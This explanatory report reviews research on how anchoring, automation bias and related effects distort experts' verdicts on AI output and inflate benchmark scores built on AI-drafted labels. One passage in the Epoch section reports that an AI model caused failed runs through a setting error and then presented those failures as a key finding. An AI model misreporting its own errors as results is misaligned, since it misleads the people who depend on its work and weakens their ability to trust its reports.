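# Cognitive biases in expert judgments of AI output: anchoring, availability, loss aversion and fatigue

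## How experts judge AI output, and what counts as a bias

Many specialists now spend part of their working time judging AI output. Doctors score medical answers, programmers approve or reject code, and researchers choose between two machine-written proposals. Much of this work cannot be checked automatically, so the expert's verdict becomes the reference label, the human answer against which AI output is scored. An error in the verdict carries into every later result that relies on it.

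Some of these errors lean in a predictable direction. Psychologists began to catalogue such biases in the 1970s, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed, for example, that seeing an arbitrary number beforehand pulls people's estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. Researchers began asking more recently how far the same biases distort expert judgments of AI output. The evidence there is strong for anchoring, whether on a number or an answer, and thin for several of the other biases.

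### Four forms of judgment

An expert can give an output a score, choose between two outputs, accept or reject a single one, or edit it.

Scores mostly go into benchmarks, the standard tests that developers and outsiders use to compare AI systems. Graders often work from a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. For *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts first listed the three to five most common tasks in their jobs, which guided the choice of test questions. They also wrote the rubrics. Expert judgment therefore shapes such a benchmark before any AI system is tested, because experts decide what earns a point.

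Choices between two outputs are the usual raw material of training by human feedback. Labellers pick the better of two answers, A and B. The developer then fits a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a number r chosen so that the probability of a labeller preferring A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The developer then trains the AI system to produce answers with a high r. Suppose two answers are equally good, but labellers pick the wordier one 60% of the time. The formula turns that preference into a reward gap of about 0.4 in favour of the wordier answer, and training pushes the system towards longer answers. Labellers who disagree at random do less harm, because their disagreements shrink the gaps between rewards without favouring any particular kind of answer.

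Accept-or-reject verdicts are closest to a practical decision. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. Its headline figure is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a share of 15.8% for the model Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. Similar verdicts affect whether a company releases a system. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, often involves a subjective rating of the model's risk, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*.

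Editing is a less obvious form of judgment, because the editor in effect approves each passage they leave unchanged. The corrected text may later serve as a reference label or training example.

### Epoch AI's grading of its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines several of these forms. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two ranked highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Because a high rank on the index did not guarantee acceptable work, the work has to be graded by hand, but this also makes the graders' reliability a concern, since the index can't be used to check their verdicts.

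Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round, in October, with 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to research planning. Each model had its own workspace, about as much context as a new hire would get, one attempt and no human help. The score was the share of rubric items that the output met. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave the two leading models of that round 65% and explained that a task would be fit to automate only at 100%. Epoch would have rejected a human's work at 65% or asked for revisions.

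The models made very different kinds of mistakes in that round. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of the tested models' answers too low, so 22% of runs returned nothing, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone who checks the settings can confirm that mistake. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph with too much information, a fault that graders can only judge by eye. Epoch's verdicts also affect its own work. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step.

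### Bias and noise

Bias is an error that leans in a predictable direction because of something that should not affect the judgment. Noise is unpredictable scatter between judges, or in one judge's repeated judgments of the same item. If the score that an output deserves were known, the two would add up neatly:

average squared error = bias² + noise²,

where the bias is the distance between the graders' average and the deserved score, and the noise is the standard deviation of their scores. Take an output that deserves a 3 out of 5. Graders give it 3.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The average squared error is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80, and most of it is noise. Now average the scores of 16 independent graders. The noise term falls to 0.04 and the bias term stays at 0.16, so bias makes up four fifths of the error that remains. More graders make a verdict steadier, but they do nothing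 about a lean that the graders share.

Noise among specialists can be very large. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton needed human preferences as a comparison to measure whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They recruited ten safety researchers and had an AI model write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues turned the scores into preferences between proposals and checked them against the preferences of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

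At first the researchers agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only for judgments that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs in which one researcher with that confidence had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

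The 77% figure therefore applies to the clearer cases, and it is rough. It comes from 85 pairs, which by a simple calculation gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The true margin is probably wider because the same proposals recur in several pairs. Baig and colleagues think the estimate is slightly low, because most of it is based on comparing scores from different researchers, who use the 1–5 scale differently.

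Recordings of the discussions suggest why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both had found its text confusing. More often, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise (23%), or gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty (21%). Misreading is plainly an error, but it is less clear that researchers err when they value novelty differently. Haste may also have contributed. Researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 in discussion for every 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's posting of *TASTE* thought this too little for a considered opinion.

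Agreement between experts measures only the noise in their judgments. If all ten researchers favored confident prose, they would agree more often, but their labels would be worse.

### The fixed-output test

To detect a bias, researchers need an experiment in which they keep the output fixed, change something irrelevant, and see whether the verdict changes. Baig and colleagues tested AI judges this way by showing each model the same two proposals in both orders. Some models changed their stated probability of preferring one proposal by as much as 25 percentage points. The quality of the proposals can't explain the change, because the text was identical both times.

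The test needs more care with human judges because they remember their first answers. Experimenters usually split reviewers at random into two groups, show both groups the same outputs, and vary one detail between them. They also need enough reviewers to distinguish a systematic difference from random variation. Suppose 100 reviewers see an output in each condition, and 30% reject it in one and 42% in the other. The standard error of that 12-point difference is close to 7 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in 13. A study with ten experts is unlikely to detect an effect of this size from one verdict each.

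It is harder to decide which details are irrelevant. A reviewer who learns that a system failed its last five tasks has a good reason to read the sixth answer more closely, and a grader who hears that a respected colleague gave an answer 4 out of 5 has learned something about the answer. Changing a verdict in these cases may be sensible. A changed verdict is clear evidence of bias only when the new detail carries no information about quality, as with a random number or a shuffled order, or when the instructions rule it out. In *TASTE*, for example, the rubric's instructions were not to focus on how well a proposal answered the research question that had prompted it. The AI judges saw that rubric and still relied on the question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from view, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

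That accuracy, though, measures agreement with experts. Nobody knows which of the proposals would have led to better research, and much safety work concerns risks from future systems that nobody can yet observe. Where no correct answer exists, the fixed-output test can still show that an irrelevant detail raised rejections from 30% to 42%, but not which group came nearer the truth or whether both were too lenient. For that, researchers need outputs whose faults they already know, often because they planted them.

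### Sensitivity and criterion

When the faults are known, an accept-or-reject task allows a finer measurement, which comes from signal detection theory, a body of mathematics with roots in the study of radar. Let H be the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer rejects and F the share of sound outputs that the same reviewer rejects by mistake. Let z convert a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

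d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The first quantity, d′, is the reviewer's sensitivity, or how well the reviewer tells faulty output from sound output. The second, c, is the criterion, or how much evidence of a fault the reviewer needs before rejecting an output. The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer an impression of how faulty it is. These impressions form two bell curves, one for sound outputs and one for faulty outputs, with the faulty curve centred d′ standard deviations higher. The reviewer rejects any output whose impression falls above a cut-off, and c is how far that cut-off lies above the midpoint between the two curves. When c is positive, the reviewer leans towards accepting.

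Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones. Then z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.10) = −1.28, so d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c = −½ (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. The reviewer distinguishes faulty outputs from sound ones fairly well and leans slightly towards accepting outputs.

Suppose that a month later the same reviewer catches only 63% of faults. The number of missed faults alone can't show whether the reviewer now wants stronger evidence before rejecting an output or has become worse at detecting faults. If the share of sound outputs rejected has also dropped, from 10% to about 4%, then d′ is still 2.12 and c has risen to about 0.72. The reviewer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones as well as before but wants stronger evidence, and so needs a different standard. If the reviewer still rejects 10% of sound outputs, d′ has fallen to about 1.6. Faults have become harder for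 this person to see, and more time per item might help.

A change in the criterion is a bias when its cause is unrelated to how likely a fault is or to the consequences of a wrong judgment. Some changes are justified. A reviewer of drug-dosing advice, for example, ought to reject on weaker evidence than a reviewer of restaurant tips, because a missed fault does more harm.

### Who counts as an expert

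In this report, an expert is someone who has trained or does paid work in the output's field, and who could recognise a fault in the output without help from an AI system. Studies differ in whom they count as experts. The doctors who worked on *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* hold medical degrees and have experience at hospitals such as Mount Sinai. The researchers in *TASTE* had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and sometimes rated proposals from parts of the field they did not know well, so a rater's expertise can vary widely from one item to the next.

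Much of the experimental work on biased labelling uses crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks through online platforms, usually without training in the subject. They are cheap enough to recruit in the hundreds that the fixed-output test requires. Their results may not carry over to experts, who could be either less or more biased. Knowledge of the subject can help an expert resist a misleading cue, and an expert may also have a reputation at stake. But experts also tend to get the items that their knowledge can't settle, and confidence in their own judgment can make a bias harder to correct. An effect found in crowd workers is a reason to look for it in experts, but its size in experts has to be measured separately.

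The effects most relevant to people who judge AI output are these:

- Anchoring: a value or answer seen before judging pulls the judgment towards it.
- Automation bias: a reviewer accepts a machine's wrong output, or misses what it failed to flag, because a machine produced it.
- Contrast effect: a reviewer rates an item lower after a good one or higher after a bad one (the opposite pull is assimilation).
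- Availability: people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.
- Loss aversion: a loss gets more weight than a gain of the same size.
- Endowment effect: people value a thing more because they already have it.
- Vigilance decrement: reviewers detect fewer faults as time on a monitoring task grows.
- Prevalence effect: reviewers miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

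## Anchoring on an answer the AI has already given

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration of anchoring, published in 1974, used a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65, even though the number had nothing to do with the United Nations.

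Experts face an anchor whenever they see an AI system's score, diagnosis or estimate before making up their own minds. But unlike the wheel's random number, the AI's answer usually contains some information about the truth. An expert who moves towards it may be anchored or may be taking good advice, and most of the difficulty in this research is telling which.

### Why an anchor pulls

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. For example, a pathologist might find anything from 20% to 40% plausible for the share of tumour cells in an image. Starting from an anchor of 70%, the pathologist would adjust down and stop near 40%, but starting from 5%, they would adjust up and stop near 20%.

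Other psychologists, notably Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, later proposed that the anchor works through selective recall. The pathologist considers whether 70% could be right by looking for signs that it is, and notices the dense clusters of tumour cells. The pathologist then thinks of those clusters first when settling on a number.

The two explanations differ on whether effort helps. If people adjust too little, experts who hurry should end up closer to the anchor than those who take their time. If people recall one-sided evidence, extra time may help little, because experts can spend it recalling more of the same. Specialists might even have more such evidence to recall. Experiments with time limits haven't settled this. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reviews two such experiments. Time limits strengthened anchoring when people predicted students'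 performance with AI help, but made no significant difference when consumers judged prices.

An anchor's pull also depends on how relevant it seems. *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* (Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on hypothetical prison sentences in which a professional judge's opinion on the case moved decisions more than a lay judge's opinion on an unrelated case. It is sensible to give more weight to a more relevant opinion, so a large pull does not necessarily indicate a large bias.

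### Measuring the pull

The usual measure is the weight of advice, which Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer introduced in 1997. It is the share of the distance from one's own first estimate to the advice that the final estimate moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first).

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40%, and settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. A pathologist who stays at 20% scores 0, and one who adopts the AI's 40% scores 1. One who moves away from the advice, to 15%, scores −0.25. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate.

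The weight of advice measures how far someone moved toward the advice, but not why. If a pathologist raises an estimate from 20% to 30% after seeing a 40%, and would have done the same had the 40% come from a colleague's note or any other source, that is anchoring. If the 40% is wrong and the pathologist accepts it because it came from a computer, that is automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring as a facet of automation bias and use one measure of reliance for both. To separate them, an experimenter has to show people the same wrong answer, telling some that it came from a machine and others that it came from a person.

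### When moving towards the AI is reasonable

It is tempting to infer that an expert who moved towards the AI must be biased. The inference fails because two estimates are often better than one. Suppose the expert's errors and the AI's are independent and lean in no particular direction, with standard deviations s_E and s_A. The weight of advice that gives the smallest average squared error is then

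best weight = s_E² / (s_E² + s_A²).

If both typically miss by 10 points, the best weight is 0.5, and the combined estimate typically misses by only about 7. If the AI misses by 20 points, the best weight is 0.2, and if it misses by 5, the best weight is 0.8. An expert who always moves halfway trusts the poor system too much and the good one too little. (People usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice.)

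Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared radiologists with a benchmark of this kind. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimated probabilities of disease. The system was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists moved towards its predictions, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues describe a reader's updated belief by

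log(updated odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds),

where the strength of the AI's evidence is how many times likelier its prediction would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. A reader who follows the rules of probability has b = d = 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is eight times likelier if the disease is present. The odds should become 2 to 1, a chance of 67%. A radiologist with d = 1 but b = 0.5 would reach only 41%. This reader has doubled the estimate under the AI's influence and still underweights the AI.

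The radiologists also tended to treat the AI's prediction and their own impression as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. A shadow that misleads the radiologist may mislead the AI too, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, which Agarwal and colleagues measured against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was highly confident but reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

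Bias is easier to see when the advice is wrong or uninformative, like the wheel's number. Following wrong advice isn't always a sign of bias, though, because nobody knows beforehand which advice is wrong, and it can be sensible to trust a system that is usually right. It is clearer evidence of bias when the expert could have seen the fault, or when the system's record didn't justify so much trust.

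### Pathologists and tumour-cell estimates

Rosbach and colleagues studied a routine task in pathology, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. One way of sequencing a tumour's DNA requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting the cells takes too long for everyday work, so pathologists estimate by eye, and they often disagree.

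The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician staff member. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Each first estimated the tumour-cell percentage in 20 images without AI. At least two weeks later, they assessed the same images again with an AI estimate on screen, along with the AI's cell markings and example images meant to explain the estimate. In both rounds, half the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working cell detector that was very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

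With the AI, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To measure how strongly the AI's estimates influenced people's, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts each aided estimate from the same person's unaided estimate and the AI's. The coefficients work roughly like the weights in an average.

| Judgments included | Coefficient on own first estimate | Coefficient on AI estimate |
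|---|---|---|
| All 560 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Without countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| With countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the first estimate | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the first estimate | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The 0.44 alone doesn't show a bias, since the AI's advice was often worth following. The 0.30 in the bottom row is stronger evidence of one, because it suggests that participants distinguished good advice from bad to some extent but still moved towards estimates worse than their own.

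Rosbach and colleagues also counted reversals, in which a participant followed the AI across the 25% threshold. Of the 560 aided judgments, 67 were reversals, of which 29 corrected a mistake and 38 overturned a correct judgment. The average error still fell, even though harmful reversals outnumbered helpful ones, because most improvements never crossed the threshold. For example, moving an estimate from 70% to 55% when the truth is 50% reduces the error by 15 points without crossing 25%.

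The 38 harmful reversals make up 7% of the 560 aided judgments, which is within the 6–11% that Rosbach and colleagues cite from earlier medical studies. The 7% understates susceptibility because the total includes many judgments in which the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong, so no harmful reversal could happen.

There were 19 harmful reversals with the countdown and 19 without. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these reversals more severe, because their average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. But with so few cases and such varied errors, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so chance could easily explain it. The evidence is stronger that time pressure modestly increased reliance on the AI, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1.

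Reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience. Other things equal, participants with more than 15 years in the field relied on it about 0.18 less than those with under five years, though only two participants had under five years. Participants who had felt sure of their unaided estimate relied on the AI slightly less, and those who felt sure of their aided estimate relied on it more.

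A serious problem with most of these figures is that no group repeated the task without AI. Everyone worked alone first and then with the AI. People who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number, and in a regression that variation can look like the AI's influence. The person's first estimate and the AI's estimate are both imperfect measures of the truth, so both would help predict the person's second estimate even if it were made without AI.

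The artefact can be large. Suppose the true percentages vary across images with a standard deviation of 25, and the pathologist's errors and the AI's each have a standard deviation of 15. If the pathologist never looked at the AI's estimate and made unrelated errors in the two rounds, the regression would still give the AI's estimate a coefficient of about 0.42. If half the variance in the pathologist's errors carried over from the first round to the second, the coefficient would be about 0.21. The artefact would also be larger where the AI was closer to the truth than the first estimate, and under time pressure, which makes first estimates noisier. The table shows both patterns.

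The reliance scale has a related weakness. It is a variant of the weight of advice that ignores direction:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|).

The pathologist who starts at 20%, sees the AI's 40% and drops to 15% scores −0.25 on the original measure. On this one the score is 5 / (25 + 5) = 0.17, so a move away from the AI counts as reliance on it. Some of the 67 reversals may also be ordinary changes of mind.

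Even so, the AI probably had some influence. In one version of the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists assessed the same patients in four sessions at least two weeks apart, sometimes with the AI's prediction and sometimes without. Their estimates shifted towards the prediction when they saw it, but not in later sessions without it. The objection therefore mainly concerns how strongly the AI influenced the pathologists. The true figure is probably below 0.44, but measuring how far below would require a group that repeated the task without the AI.

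### Wrong suggestions in breast screening

An earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), studied how suggestions from a supposed AI system affect how radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Sánchez (2026) describes the design in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. The 27 radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

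When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and among inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%.

These drops are large, but they combine the harm from wrong suggestions with whatever help the correct ones gave, because the study compared readings made with each. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had not compared these results with readings done without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. If very experienced radiologists would have rated 70% of these mammograms correctly on their own, correct suggestions would account for about 12 points of the 37-point gap and wrong ones for about 25.

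Ten correct suggestions in a row had also given the readers a reason to trust the system, and no patient depended on the result. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is much higher than that of systems in clinical use. The experiment is good evidence that experienced radiologists can follow a wrong suggestion about an image they are trained to read, but it is weak evidence of how often they do so in a clinic.

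Automation bias can also occur when the machine gives no warning. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and its organisers had deliberately chosen many cases with AI errors. Readers seem to have taken the missing prompt as an answer that there was nothing to find.

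### Does an AI label add to the pull?

None of the experiments described so far attributed the same wrong answer to a person, so they can't separate automation bias from ordinary anchoring. A few others did vary the source. In one that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same incorrect advice but were told it came from either an AI system or a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount either way.

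*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list marking each answer right or wrong, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which made the fair score 8 and the proposal too harsh, while others saw one with a single right answer, which made the fair score 2 and the proposal too lenient. A label attributed the proposed score to either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own scores, and Goulas and colleagues measured how far they were from the fair score.

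When the proposal was too harsh, the teachers' scores were on average 1.38 points from the fair score if the proposal was labeled as a colleague's and 1.58 points if it was labeled as the AI's. This raw difference of 0.20 points grows to 0.30 when Goulas and colleagues adjust for the teachers' backgrounds and regions. Their headline figure, a 22% larger gap under the AI label, uses the adjusted estimate. When the proposal was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 for a colleague and 1.81 for the AI, with no significant difference. The lenient estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval, from −0.63 to 0.41, includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. In a combined analysis, though, the label's effect was significantly larger for harsh scores than for lenient ones.

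Under either label, the average teacher who saw the harsh proposal of 5 ended about a point and a half from the fair score of 8, roughly half the distance between the two, even though the fair score could be read off the list. This gap was larger than the effect of the label. Anchoring on the 5 probably explains much of it, but no group graded the exercise without a proposed score, and some teachers may mark more strictly than two points per answer.

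Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers are reluctant to overrule a harsh AI because it seems competent. The evidence for this is weak. The teachers rated the grader's ability after giving their own score, so the ratings may partly justify a decision they had already made. On average, they also rated the human grader as more able than the AI, whether the scores were harsh or lenient, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation.

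Wunderlich and colleagues asked 273 volunteers, many of them recruited through sports teams and coaches, to estimate win probabilities for 70 matches at the 2024 Olympics. For most matches, the volunteers saw a figure attributed to an expert or to an AI, which the researchers had set somewhat above or below a realistic value. The high and low figures were about 15 points apart, and they moved the volunteers' estimates apart by 4.75 points, about a third of that distance. The researchers randomly assigned who saw which figure, so this result doesn't depend on comparing a first estimate with a second one. Whether the figure was attributed to an expert or to an AI had no clear effect.

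The pull was about 5.4 points for figures with the AI label and 4.1 for those with the expert label, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.16). The AI label's extra pull was about a tenth of the distance in both studies, 1.3 points out of 15 in the forecasting study and 0.3 out of 3 for harsh scores in the grading study, so this result conflicts with the one for teachers less than it seems to. The forecasting study was too imprecise to tell an effect of that size from zero. Together, the experiments suggest that a wrong answer pulls about as strongly whether it comes from a person or a machine, with the AI label adding a little at most.

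Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, tested a different kind of number, an AI-detection score. They gave 214 university teachers the same student paper with a report from a fictitious AI-detection tool. The average mark was 73.3 out of 100 when the report put the paper's AI-written content at 7%, and 60.6 when the figure was 87%. Some teachers also saw four sentences highlighted in red, with a note that they needed checking. These teachers' average marks were 71.9 at 7% and 51.6 at 87%.

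Du and colleagues describe the detection score as an anchor, but simple anchoring would have had the opposite effect. Marks and detection scores both run from 0 to 100, so a teacher pulled towards the score would have given a higher mark after seeing 87 than after seeing 7. The teachers more likely read a high score as evidence of cheating and lowered their marks. Lower ratings for originality are defensible, since a paper written by a machine is little evidence of a student's originality. The drop in their ratings of logical structure, from 4.5 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale without highlighting, is harder to defend because the arguments were in the same order whoever had written them. However, the teachers may not have judged these qualities separately, since their ratings of originality, language and structure rose and fell almost together.

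The experiment is still a reason to be careful about showing graders an automatic score next to the work. Such a score can change the mark even when it isn't a suggested mark. Only 16 of the 214 teachers had ever used a detection tool, so few of them can have had much experience of how often such tools are wrong.

### Whether expertise protects

Experience weakened the pull in some of these studies but never removed it. The most experienced pathologists relied on the AI less than their junior colleagues did, and very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Among the Olympic forecasters, the pull was 4.1 points for people who rated their knowledge of the sport highly and 5.9 for the rest, although Wunderlich and colleagues did not test whether that difference could be due to chance. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label's effect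 did not vary significantly with years of teaching. The label's effect on harsh scores was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt at ease with technology.

In the classic study of experts and anchors, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) gave estate agents and students information about a house, including a listing price that the researchers had altered. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, recounts that the agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, anchored on the price as heavily as the students did. A listing price is normally some evidence of a house's value, so it was reasonable for the agents to use it, but they gave a wrong account of their own reasoning. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the agents denied it and credited the property's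 features and their professional judgment.

Requarth also cites German legal professionals who rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence and gave longer sentences after higher rolls. The rolls had no bearing on the right sentence, so this is a clear example of bias in trained people.

The agents' denial shows that asking experts whether the AI influenced them is a poor test. In the forecasting study, 51% of the volunteers said neither the expert's figures nor the AI's had been helpful, but their estimates had still moved by 2.7 points.

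Knowledge of AI may not protect experts either. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Half received a language model's suggestions for six cases, with serious errors planted in three. They reasoned less accurately than the other half, who received the unaltered suggestions. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

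The same pull may harm highly skilled experts more. Under the formula for the best weight, an expert who typically misses by 10 points should give a weight of 0.5 to an AI that also misses by 10. An expert who misses by 5 should give that AI only 0.2. If both move halfway to the AI's answer, the weaker expert's typical error falls from 10 points to about 7, while the stronger expert's rises from 5 to about 5.6. Requarth describes a study with a result that fits this pattern. Fifty professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, and the six most skilled found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the tool.

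## When reviewers start from AI-made labels or advice

A pathologist whose judgment shifts towards a wrong AI estimate may harm one patient. If the estimate then becomes a reference label, it also distorts benchmark scores, including the score of the AI that made it.

The process usually has four steps. A model drafts a label for each item. A reviewer confirms or corrects the draft. The confirmed label goes into a benchmark as the human answer, and developers then score models against it, often including the model that wrote the drafts. Suppose that model is right on 70% of items, and that reviewers keep every correct draft and 40% of the wrong ones. Its score will be

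measured accuracy = 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.82.

The model gains 12 points without getting any more items right. A rival that is also right on 70% of items, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, would lose about 8 points because it would usually give the right answer on the 12% of items that now have a wrong reference label. It could regain some of those points only by making the same mistakes as the first model.

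Benchmarks already rely on edited drafts. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes a yearly test of systems that search documents and write answers. It uses the term "fully manual" for a setting in which human assessors edited the list of facts that a good answer should contain, rather than writing it from scratch. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), the organisers of the previous year's test compared several ways of judging whether a document is relevant. Having assessors edit or filter a language model's judgments did not seem to bring the ranking of systems any closer to the fully manual ranking. A ranking can stay the same despite many wrong labels, so this result is little evidence about single judgments. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge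 Evaluations*, warns that such checks can turn into rubber-stamping.

### The drafting system's advantage

The first measurement of this effect came from a study of grammatical annotation, *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016). The annotators were five students who had studied linguistics and had spent months annotating sentences. For each of 360 sentences, one student marked from scratch which word depended on which other word, and how, and a second student reviewed the result. Two others reviewed annotations made by parsers, which are programs that do the same task. One reviewed the output of the Turbo parser and the other reviewed the output of the RBG parser. Reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had made the draft.

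The result was three sets of reference labels for the same sentences. The table shows each parser's score against each set, which is the share of words where the parser matched both the link and the type of relation.

| Who drafted the reference labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers score the same on labels that began as human drafts, but each scores three or four points higher than the other on labels that began as its own output. Each also scores two or three points higher on labels drafted by the other parser than on those drafted by humans, because the two parsers make some of the same choices. Drafting labels with a different model from the one being tested would therefore reduce the inflation in scores but not remove it.

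To check whether the parsers were right and the people wrong, Berzak and colleagues had the fifth student rank the competing labels wherever they differed, without knowing their origin. These judges preferred the human-drafted label in 57–64% of cases. This rose to 74–85% where a reviewer had approved a choice that only one of the parsers made. Where both parsers had made the same choice, the judges were almost evenly split. So a parser's advantage on its own drafts came largely from errors that reviewers approved, while some of the advantage that the two parsers shared may have come from correct labels.

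### GPT-4's score on labels it had suggested

Language models have made it easy to draft labels for tasks much less clear-cut than grammar. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowd workers to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, workers read 200 excerpts about vaccination and the COVID-19 pandemic and decided which of 20 themes each one contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or pressure from family. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers had no help, while others saw themes GPT-4 had suggested.

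Crowd workers chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had suggested when they worked without help, and 81–87% when the suggestions were on screen. The share stayed in that range whether the suggestions appeared as plain text, as text with a note that they came from AI, or as highlighted answers, so telling workers about the AI did little to reduce its influence.

To measure GPT-4's performance, Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the model's labels that the reference also contains, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the model found. Then

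F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose GPT-4 finds a theme in 30 excerpts and an unaided crowd finds it in 20, with 12 in common. Measured against the crowd's labels, GPT-4's precision is 12/30 = 0.40, its recall is 12/20 = 0.60, and its F1 is 0.48. If the crowd sees GPT-4's suggestions and finds the theme in 28 excerpts, including 23 of GPT-4's 30, precision rises to 0.77, recall to 0.82 and F1 to 0.79, although GPT-4's labels have not changed.

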